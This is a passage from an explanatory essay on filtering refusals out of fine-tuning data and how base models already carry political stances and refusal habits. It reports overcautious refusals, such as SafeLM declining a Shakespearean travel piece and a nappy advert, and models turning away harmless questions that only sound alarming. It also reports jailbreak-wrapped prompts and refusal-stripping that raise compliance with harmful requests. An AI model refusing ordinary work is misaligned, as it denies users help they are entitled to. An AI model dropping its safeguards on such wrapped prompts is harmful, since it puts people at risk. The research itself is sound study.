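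Models trained on filtered data nevertheless comply more because they generalise. Two studies show how far models can generalise from training data that contain very little information about what to do with a request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned models on answers without the instructions. The models learned to follow instructions, even though such training can directly teach only which answers are common, p(y), and not which answer belongs to which request. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also trained on answers alone. Its models declined unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on complete pairs, although no example had linked a refusal to the request that prompted it.

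The model must therefore learn much of how to match an answer to a request during pretraining, while fine-tuning shifts which kinds of answer it tends to give. In the example, all 905 remaining answers do what the user asked. When somebody makes one of the 95 missing kinds of request, the model's response comes partly from the general habit of compliance it learned from those answers and partly from what the base model associates with the subject, which can include declining.

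### When silence preserves the starting values

Preference optimisation has a mathematical result that makes the best case for leaving things out. In its standard form, the developer gives each answer y a reward r(y) and charges a penalty for moving the model away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(m, π_ref)

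where π_ref is the reference model's distribution over answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has a practical purpose. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the best strategy is to produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over.

To find the optimum for one request, take the derivative of this expression with respect to the probability of each answer, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With λ as the multiplier for that constraint, the derivative is zero when

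r(y) − β(log(m(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for m(y) gives

m(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. The optimum is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards answers that earn more.

If every answer earns the same reward c, then exp(c/β) multiplies every term in the numerator, and Z also equals exp(c/β) because the reference probabilities add up to 1. The two cancel, leaving m(y) = π_ref(y). Moving away from the reference model would incur the penalty without increasing the reward. This holds even if the constant differs between requests. If the reference model is the base model, the result is exactly the condition for non-interference. A developer who expresses no preference between answers on some subject therefore gets the base model's values on that subject.

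Having no preference is different from rewarding compliance. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 95% of the time, and the developer gives refusals a reward of 0 and all other answers a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the odds of compliance rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and the share of compliant answers rises from 5% to 28%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99.9%. In the limit, the developer forbids refusals altogether. Korbak and colleagues describe the same operation for a dialogue system that must never swear, which sets the probability of every text containing a curse to 0 and rescales the rest.

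A reward that forbids refusals gives the same formula as filtering, except that each request keeps its full weight. The reward applies to every request in the training set, including those the model would nearly always have refused, whereas refusal filtering gives those requests almost no weight. Filtering also pushes less directly against refusing. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats dropping bad examples as a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which a kept example is weighted in proportion to its reward and a dropped one has zero weight. Ordinary SFT is the case where every kept example has a reward of 1. A deleted refusal therefore adds no term that would make refusing less probable, and refusing becomes rarer only because other answers become more common.

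The constant-reward result assumes that training can set the answers to each request separately. A real network uses the same weights for all requests, so training on one kind changes the answers to others. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this effect in seven chat models that already refused harmful requests. There were 21 training runs on each of three harmless instruction datasets, all using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Refusal weakened in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 on Dolly and 15 on Code-Alpaca. The median rise in compliance with harmful requests was 22 percentage points for both Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for Code-Alpaca.

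Training on narrow task data, such as school mathematics problems, mostly changed refusal rates by only a few points. That fits the idea that a model learns a general habit of compliance from general-purpose answers. But the mathematics data raised harmful compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points, and changing the random seed alone could move the result by as much as 26 points. The study also found that the models' internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even where the models had become more likely to comply with both.

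How well a value survives fine-tuning also depends on when the model acquired it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) fine-tuned several models on the same mathematics problems after safety training. Models that had learned safety only during instruction tuning lost much of it, while those that had also learned it in pretraining became only marginally easier to attack. This is encouraging for developers who want to avoid interfering with a base model, because it suggests that leaving a subject out of the fine-tuning data is a fairly good way to preserve what the model learned about it in pretraining, though a poor way to preserve what it learned later.

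### What the early filters deleted

In the formula, R is a set that somebody has already defined. In practice a developer needs a procedure for deciding which answers belong to it, and the early filters matched text against a list of phrases. Willison, in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, compared the original WizardLM data with the version that Hartford trained on. The original had 70,000 pairs and the new one 54,974, so the filter had removed 15,026, or 21%. (The shorter file has "unfiltered" in its name.)

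Willison drew random samples of ten deleted pairs and soon found harmless ones. In one, the user asks for the most frequent digit in a text but forgets to supply the text, and the assistant apologises and asks for it. Hartford's script deleted any answer containing a string from a list, and this one contained "I'm sorry,". The list also included "I cannot assist", which appears in the refusal to help the imaginary spy, but it had "respectful", "morally" and "I am an" as well. Matching those strings literally would delete advice on writing a respectful letter of complaint, and a sample job application that begins "I am an accountant".

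Published lists of this kind went further and included moral and political vocabulary. One contains "ethics", "illegal", "harmful" and "hate speech", as well as "feminism", "transgender", "lgbt", "racial", "gender inequality", "communist" and "capitalism". It also contains "It is important to", which can introduce a warning about drugs or advice on watering tomatoes.

A filter like this removes much more than refusals. It would be hard to write a speech for or against legalising drugs without the word "illegal" or "harmful", so a filter with those entries would delete most such speeches even though they do what the user asked. A filter like this would also delete essays praising or attacking capitalism. This leaves fewer examples on contested subjects, so the model has to extrapolate about them from other examples.

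Deleting answers that contain certain words can also shift the balance of opinion in those that remain. Imagine 100 answers about whether companies should have to publish what they pay men and women, with 60 in favour and 40 against. If 30 of the answers in favour and 4 of those against mention "gender inequality", deleting every answer with that phrase leaves 30 in favour and 36 against. Support drops from 60% to 45%, even though nobody set out to oppose the policy. Both versions of the WizardLM data are public, so anyone could check whether this happened there by classifying the stances in the deleted answers and comparing them with the rest. Willison was looking for accidental deletions and did not count stances.

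Such broad lists are used because an explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal is enough to teach a model not to assist with it, even without an explicit refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split answers to harmful requests into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the explanation that follows it. They then fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary pairs and 256 safety pairs, varying only which parts of the safety answers they kept. Deleting the stock refusals made almost no difference to how often the base version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests. It complied with 2% in each of two test sets when the safety answers kept both parts, and with 2% and 6% when they kept only the explanations.

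A filter that catches only stock refusals can leave behind explanations that still teach a model to decline. To catch these, a phrase list needs words like "illegal" and "harmful", which are also common in ordinary political writing. The developer has to separate moralising from discussion, and a list of strings can do that only crudely.

Kim and Kim's results also support Hartford's complaint that stock refusals make models react to words instead of meanings. The model trained on both the stock refusals and the explanations complied with 39% of the harmless requests in a set designed to look harmful, such as a question about shooting a good photo. Removing the stock refusals raised compliance to 71%. Kim and Kim then put the refusal sentence back only in answers to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from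 88% to 72%, while the models trained with other trigger words stayed at 88% or above. Developers can fix this by deleting the refusal sentence from each answer, which keeps the moral judgment in the explanation.

### Training with and without safety data

Training the same model with and without safety data is the most direct way to see what refusals contribute. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues did this with Meta's LLaMA 7B in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They added between 100 and 2,000 safety pairs to 20,000 general instruction-response pairs from Alpaca. In each safety pair, GPT-3.5 responded safely to a dangerous request, usually by refusing. Without these pairs, 44 of the model's first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety pairs, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

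Adding safety data barely changed the model's general ability. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety pairs. But the model with 2,000 safety pairs responded with unnecessary caution to more than half of 50 harmless but alarming-sounding questions. Refusals also generalised unevenly. Models that had learned to refuse from questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with unsafe instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models that had learned from instructions.

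A few refusals thus have a large effect. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which summarises the earlier evidence, a model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic requests when refusals make up about 5% of its fine-tuning pairs. Refusals made up 9.5% of the 1,000 pairs in the example above, so by this estimate deleting them would remove the main thing that teaches the model to decline.

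*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a larger comparison for an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Its developers repeated the fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter version without their safety datasets.

| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
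| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The safety score mostly measures how often a model refuses unsafe requests, though two of the six tests also give credit for answering harmless ones. It fell by 18 points while most other scores stayed about the same, and the developers concluded that safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest. This supports the practical claim that a developer can remove refusals without damaging a model's mathematics or general knowledge.

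The score of 74.7 is still high for a model with no dedicated safety data. This may be partly because the developers removed whole datasets but did not search the others for refusals. The remaining data included real conversations with OpenAI's models and answers written by GPT-4o, and either could contain refusals or cautious advice. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a model would behave if its fine-tuning data had no refusals.

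*Tulu 3* also gives results for Hermes 3, whose developers did remove refusals. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 57.9 on the same safety average, compared with 76.5 for Meta's own assistant built on Llama 3.1 70B and 94.4 for Tulu 3 at the same size after SFT. Hermes 3 still refused 54.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. It refused only 26.7% when the requests were wrapped in text designed to talk a model out of its safeguards. These models differ in much besides refusals, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of filtering. But a model can evidently decline about half of a set of harmful requests after its developers have removed refusals from the data. The filtering may have missed some refusals, the model may have learned some caution from the "Steering and Alignment" data, or the tendency may come from Llama 3.1.

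Bianchi and colleagues came closer to testing a model's stance, rather than its compliance, when they reworded hateful and controversial instructions as requests for an opinion. The model without safety data would often comply when told to write a reason why violence against women is a migrants' issue. When asked whether it thought this was true, it gave safe answers, as did the models with safety data, typically by rejecting the claim. Leaving out the safety data changed what the model would write on instruction much more than the opinion it gave when asked. That opinion could have come from LLaMA's pretraining or from the 20,000 Alpaca answers, which another company's model had generated.

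## The values a base model already carries

Some of a model's opinions may come from pretraining, as with the LLaMA model that Bianchi and colleagues tested. Researchers can look for such values in the pretraining text and in the answers of base models not yet trained as assistants, neither of which refusal filtering changes.

### Political text in the corpus

Most companies do not publish their pretraining data, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three open models whose corpora don't overlap. The newest version of their paper covers OLMo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI), Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew a random sample of about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, then removed anything not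 in English. Only OLMo 3 has public post-training data, so they examined that too.

Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as leaning, that label counted. "Neutral" included centrist politics as well as pages with no politics, such as cancer research and sports reports.

| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
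|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Final part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 SFT data | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | Preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

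Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. Documents with either leaning make up 5.4% of the pretraining data on average and 2.46% of the post-training data. The post-training data is more lopsided but far smaller. The SFT data takes up 3 gigabytes, while Dolma 3 takes up 4.05 terabytes.

The classifier makes a fair number of mistakes. On American news articles rated by people, it identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Its left-leaning labels were correct 83% of the time and its right-leaning labels 80%. It did better on 145 political documents from a Dolma corpus, identifying 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Because it misses a larger share of left-leaning documents, the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. Using the news figures, multiplying each count by the share of labels that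 were correct and dividing by the share of such documents the classifier identified raises Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 2.3.

That correction is rough because neutral documents made up 39% of the news test but about 95% of the real corpora. If the classifier wrongly labels even 1% of neutral documents as political, those errors make up a substantial part of the political total.

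Ceron and colleagues also checked the direction of the imbalance by counting documents from 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matching documents in the three corpora that record web addresses. The check is not fully independent of the classifier, since it counted only documents that the classifier had marked as political. Of the 94 outlets, 74 (79%) were left-leaning, so the corpora largely reproduce the mix of popular news sites.

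The labels themselves depend on an American political baseline. The classifier's instructions list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the legal name. They also define left and right by the positions of the Democratic and Republican parties. An article that takes public health care for granted might therefore count as left-leaning, though many European conservatives would see nothing partisan in it. The ratios are good evidence that the corpora lean left by American standards, but not everyone would measure the lean from the same point.

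### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues tested whether a slant in the corpus carries over to the model. They compared the stances in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues including welfare, migration and environmental protection.

Another language model judged whether each political document in the data supported or opposed a policy. With S supporting documents and O opposing ones, the dataset's score is (S − O) / (S + O), which runs from −1 to 1. RefinedWeb leaned strongly towards stronger environmental protection, with 839 documents supporting it and 217 opposing it, for a score of 0.59. It was nearly balanced on restricting migration, with 234 documents in support and 280 opposed, for a score of −0.09.

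The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, for instance that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They varied the wording and the instructions and sampled 2,160 answers to each statement. A model that always took the same side on a policy would score 1 or −1.

They then paired the eight data scores with the eight model scores and calculated the correlation, r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven model-dataset combinations, five of which involve versions of OLMo 3. Among the base models, OLMo 3 had correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 with its two pretraining datasets, Falcon 2 had 0.88 with RefinedWeb, and Pythia had 0.66 with The Pile.

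With only eight data points, the correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with no relation, and many of its answers were unusable. A correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a model leans. If a model took every stance in its corpus at half the intensity, or agreed slightly more with every statement, r would still be 1. A correlation of 0.88 therefore means that models tend to be most favourable to the policies their data favours most. It does not mean that 88% of a model's politics comes from its data.

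The corpora are also too similar for the correlation to identify a cause. RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997 over the eight issues, so Falcon 2's stances must correlate at 0.84 or higher with The Pile, which it was not trained on. Most English text on the web may share the same pattern of opinion, and Ceron and colleagues present the result only as an association.

The comparison between training stages is more useful for judging refusal filtering. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, though less strongly, and the correlation with the data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after SFT. At least in this family, the direction of the model's stances was set before any assistant training. A developer who started from such a model and added nothing would pass the non-interference test but still release a model that leans left on most of the eight issues.

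### Would equal numbers be neutral?

Under non-interference, balancing the corpus with one right-leaning document for each left-leaning one would only produce a different baseline, chosen by whoever did the balancing. In the Dolma 3 sample, this would mean discarding 7,936 of the 18,196 left-leaning documents, or 44%.

Equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents would not guarantee even-handedness, because the two groups often cover different topics. In the sampled data, minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing appeared mainly in left-leaning documents, while gun laws, taxation and Christianity appeared mainly in right-leaning ones. A corpus with 100 left-leaning documents about housing and 100 right-leaning documents about guns would have a 1:1 ratio, but a model trained on it would read only one side of each subject. Balancing every issue separately would fix that,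 but someone would have to choose the issues and decide whether a long book counts the same as a short blog post.

Equal numbers would not suit questions of fact either, such as whether the climate is warming. Ceron and colleagues consider real political neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion the same opportunity would include defenses of Nazism. Rather than recommend equal balance, they ask developers to document what their data contains. This resembles the "political nutrition label" of Fisher and colleagues, and people building on a base model would at least know what they were starting with.

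### State media in the pretraining data

Changing the pretraining text and observing the result provides stronger evidence than a correlation. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues did this with Chinese state media, which supply a lot of freely available text in consistent phrasing.

In CulturaX, a public dataset of web pages, about 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) share long runs of words with news that the Chinese state scripted or promoted through an official app. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the proportion reaches 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents come from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this text in the dataset.

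The researchers continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received articles that the government had scripted, another received other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. All the versions then received the same fine-tuning on English instructions. The researchers asked them 144 political questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a Llama 2 that had only the fine-tuning.

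After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora also raised favourability, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes, while the model trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country".

The fine-tuning data was the same for every version, so it cannot explain the differences between them. A developer could inspect every instruction pair, find no propaganda and no refusals, and still release a model whose answers favour a government. But the effect is probably smaller in a commercial model than in this experiment. The scripted articles came last in pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and Waight and colleagues don't know how closely their procedure resembles what large companies do.

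The researchers looked for the same influence in commercial models by asking questions in two languages. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about China without knowing which language each prompt was in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. The researchers then compared answers about 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, the models were more favourable to the government when asked in the national language than in English. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference or the English answers were slightly more favourable.

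The commercial models in that audit date from 2023 and 2024, but the team has since repeated it with current ones. Across 38 countries, press freedom and favourable answers had a correlation of −0.89. Other things about a country could affect how its citizens write about their government, but together with the Llama experiment, the correlation makes state media a likely cause of the favourable answers. The result also complicates the baseline for non-interference, because a base model may have different distributions of stances in English and Chinese.

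### Base models that refuse

Pretraining can also teach a model to refuse. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They labelled the text as an exchange between a user and an assistant, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were not declining at random.

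The base model LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT answers posted online can't explain these refusals. They were short and blunt, and often included a claim not to understand the request or not to know how to help, whereas the chat version's refusals contained long moral explanations. Pythia, whose corpus is also older than ChatGPT, refused 13% in a follow-up check. People wrote "Sorry, I can't help with that" to each other online long before there were chatbots, so a refusal is a reasonable prediction of what comes after a request for help.

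Qwen and Gemma are weaker evidence about what ordinary web text teaches. The Qwen2 technical report describes using earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text and adding instruction data to the corpus. If Qwen 1.5, the previous version, used similar data, its "base" model had already been trained on something close to SFT data. Google filtered Gemma 2's corpus to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Such a filter can make a model more likely to refuse without adding any refusals, because it deletes examples of people answering dangerous questions, so refusals make up a larger share of the remaining answers.

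The 48% is therefore an average over three different models, and small changes to the prompt can shift it considerably. But the LLaMA result is directly relevant to Hartford's project, which began with LLaMA, and it supports Cognitive Computations' concession about the model's "inherent ethical beliefs". Refusals learned in pretraining may also partly explain why Hermes 3 still declined so many harmful requests.

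Whether newer base models refuse a request can depend on the first few characters of the answer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave the base version of OLMo 3 7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that sounded similar. They fixed only those first characters and let the model write the rest. An apologetic opening made it refuse harmless requests too, such as one about stopping a computer process. With other openings, it produced harmful content for between 0.2% and 42.4% of the unsafe requests. Both the main pretraining data and the later, more selective part contain documents with paragraphs that begin like a chatbot's refusal.

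### Values that developers put into pretraining

Some developers now shape these tendencies on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* filtered 600 billion tokens of text with a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. It also rewrote harmful web pages into 100 billion tokens of safer material and turned harmful prompts into dialogues in which someone refuses. The success rate of attacks on its models fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

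*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text and tests the resulting base models before any fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions trained with reflections. The paper also gives examples of unwanted refusals by SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*. It refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and to design an advertisement for nappies on the grounds that the product was for children.

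Someone who downloaded a base model of this kind and fine-tuned it without refusals would be building on values that another developer had carefully chosen, and non-interference would require them to preserve those values. A corpus not filtered for safety would avoid this problem, but it would still carry the outlook of its writers, as would a corpus of only historical texts.

### One model, many voices

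A good objection to saying that a base model has values is that any slant in its output comes from the prompt. If the prompt introduces a speaker who claims to be a Democrat, the model tends to continue with a Democrat's opinions, and if the speaker claims to be a Republican, it tends to continue with a Republican's. It can write both because its corpus contains both. On this view, the model has a large collection of stances rather than one of its own.

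Opinion surveys support part of the objection. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues observed that base models came closer than post-trained ones to the spread of answers in human surveys. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three newer base models and their post-trained versions, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of Americans. Each base model answered every question 100 times as the participant in an interview, sometimes after a line stating the participant's politics, religion or income. Another model sorted the free-text answers into the survey's four options.

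The gap between a model and the public is half the sum of the absolute differences in each option's share, which is the proportion of answers that would have to change for the two to match. The average gap was between 25% and 27% for the base models and between 37% and 46% for the post-trained models, even though the post-trained models were instructed to represent the full range of American opinion when no group was specified. The post-trained models' answers also repeated one another's wording much more than the base models' answers did.

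The base models also roughly preserved the relations between groups, with differences about 70% as large as those between real groups. The post-trained models doubled the differences, so a "very conservative" participant was somewhat of a caricature.

So base models do express a range of opinions, and post-training removes some of that variety. But they don't closely match the public. A model that chose each of the four options equally often would have had an average gap of 27%, hardly worse than the base models. The base models did clearly better than such a model would on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option. The survey also covered only economic opinions and was several years older than much of the models' training text.

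The distribution also depends on how researchers measure it. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) separates a model's behaviour (the probabilities it gives to each answer) from its knowledge (the percentages it writes when asked how people would respond). Earlier work found that the stated percentages were closer to real opinion, while the probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. Grief-Albert and colleagues likewise found that post-trained models were generally better than base models at estimating the public's answers when asked directly. A model can therefore describe a range of views that it rarely expresses. Someone who asks it whether drugs should be legal gets an answer drawn from those probabilities, and would have to ask what other people believe to get the range.

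The objection is right that a base model does not have a single stance the way a person does. But that does not make the model neutral, because a collection of voices can lean one way overall, even if the model can argue either side on request.

### Choosing the assistant selects a voice

An assistant cannot use all these voices at once. Suppose a base model writes in the voice of character c with probability w(c). Its overall chance of supporting a policy is then

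b(support) = sum over all c of w(c) × P(support | c).

Training or prompting a model to answer as an assistant changes the weights w(c). That can change the stance even if every character's opinions stay exactly as they were. Imagine a model with three voices:

| Voice | Supports legalising drugs | Weight in the base model | Weight in the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum poster | 60% | 60% | 5% |
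| Journalist | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Professional adviser | 20% | 10% | 80% |

The base model supports drug legalisation in 50% of its answers (36 + 12 + 2), and the assistant supports it in 25% (3 + 6 + 16). Fine-tuning on polite, well-organised answers that sound more like an adviser than a forum poster is enough to cause this drop, even if the data contains no refusals and no mention of drugs.

Pythia's refusals are a real example of this kind of selection. Pythia refused 13% of harmful instructions when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, though in many cases it did so by claiming to be incapable of the task. The model's weights were the same in both cases. A prompt that introduced a criminal's henchman would probably have produced a less scrupulous character.

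Grief-Albert and colleagues explain their survey results with a similar account, the persona selection model, in which post-training narrows the base model's many characters to one helpful assistant. If so, a finished model asked to answer as a conservative voter gives an assistant's impression of one, which may be why its answers are exaggerated. The researchers acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training makes outputs less varied without selecting any character. Nobody has yet established which stage of post-training removes the variety.

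Non-interference has a problem with either choice of baseline. If the baseline is the base model's whole range of voices, turning the model into an assistant already departs from it, before any decision about refusals. If the baseline is instead what the base model writes when prompted to act as an assistant, it depends on how the prompt describes the assistant, as Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% shows, and on what the corpus contains about assistants. In a corpus collected since 2022, much of that material is likely to be about ChatGPT or written by it.

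## What the remaining instruction data teaches

The answers that remain after refusal filtering help determine which of the voices a base model can produce becomes the assistant's. Some of these answers favor one side of a contested question, and the model learns from them too, even if the developer kept them only because they were helpful. Two studies have measured how far such data shifts a model's stances, one using ordinary instruction datasets and the other using opinions mixed in known proportions.

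### Following a stance through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 base models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion. They saved copies of each model throughout training and asked every copy the same 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, climate change, religion and the death penalty. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They kept questions such as whether a country should stop immigration and left out questions of fact, such as the current rate of immigration.

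Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to get each stance's share. They call the change in this share over a stage of training the stance's drift. If 20% of a model's answers are neutral before training and 58% afterwards, the neutral stance has drifted by 0.38. Non-interference would require zero drift for every stance.

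The labels seem fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers. But the neutral label covers answers that avoid taking a position as well as answers that set out both sides, so a refusal to discuss immigration counts as neutral.

### Two ordinary datasets

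The researchers trained separate copies of each base model on two popular datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. They used about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, which consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca has about 47,000 training examples, which an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 examples written by people. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted to improve how well models follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

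Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama 3's share of neutral answers about immigration by 0.38. After only 9% of the training, the share was already close to its peak. Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by only 0.01. Instead, support for immigration rose by 0.15, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16. The other models showed the same general pattern, and across topics WildChat made models more neutral while Alpaca made them more supportive.

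Both versions of the model started from identical weights, so the difference between them must come from the fine-tuning. But WildChat and Alpaca differ in size, in the requests they contain and in the model that wrote the answers, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most. The "support" that Alpaca produces is for whatever the topic is, which can be religion or the death penalty as well as immigration, so it isn't a lean to the left or right. Bhatia and colleagues connect this support with earlier findings that synthetic instruction data tends to be too agreeable.

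They also searched each dataset for examples similar in meaning to their 550 questions and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each example. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Each model had therefore moved towards the most common stance in its data.

### What deleting WildChat's refusals might do

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to respond to contested questions with something close to a refusal. To check, they examined 500 of the neutral examples and found that 62% resembled refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

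A refusal filter is meant to delete these answers. If the sample is representative of all the neutral examples, a filter that removed every refusal-like answer and nothing else would change the data on contested questions as follows.

| Type of answer | Share before filtering | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a refusal | 45% | 0% |
| Balanced | 27% | 50% |
| Takes a side | 28% | 50% |

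By the researchers' definition, the neutral share of the data would fall from 72% to 50%. A model trained on the filtered data might therefore take sides more often, making it less neutral in stance than one trained on the original. Filtering would also widen any gap between support and opposition. If 18 of every 100 original examples support a policy and 10 oppose it, support leads by 8 percentage points before filtering and by about 14 afterwards, because the same 28 examples now make up half the data.

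In defense of filtering, the share of balanced answers also rises, from 27% to 50%. The filtered data would better serve someone who asks about immigration and wants to read both sides. Whether the filter makes the data more or less neutral depends on whether declining to answer counts as neutral.

All this is an inference from the make-up of the data. Bhatia and colleagues did not train a model on filtered WildChat, and the result could differ from what the data suggests. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, describes a case in which deleting examples had almost no effect. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from a larger Gemini model, and it learned to doubt that the year was really 2026. Deleting the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date did not remove the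 doubt, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with ones from other companies' models did. The researchers do not know whether the model learned the doubt from milder examples left in the data or inferred a whole character from the remaining data. If evasiveness works the same way, a model trained on filtered WildChat could be nearly as noncommittal as one trained on the full dataset.

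An experiment could settle the matter by training the same base model separately on four versions of WildChat: the original, one without the refusal-like answers, one with the same number of examples removed at random, and one that keeps every request but replaces each refusal-like answer with a balanced one. The random removal would show the effect of having less data. The stance classifier would need separate labels for declining and for presenting both sides, since a single neutral label would combine the two.

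### Why ordinary preference data changes little

Preference optimisation seems more likely than SFT to instil values, because it rewards some answers over others. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by training their SFT models further on two standard collections of human and AI preferences, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. They used three algorithms. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer is more probable by a set margin.

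The stances from SFT mostly persisted. On abortion, for instance, training on UltraFeedback raised support by between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the algorithm. The researchers call the changes minimal, but on some topics they were not. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. But none of these algorithms changed the neutral share as much as WildChat had on immigration.

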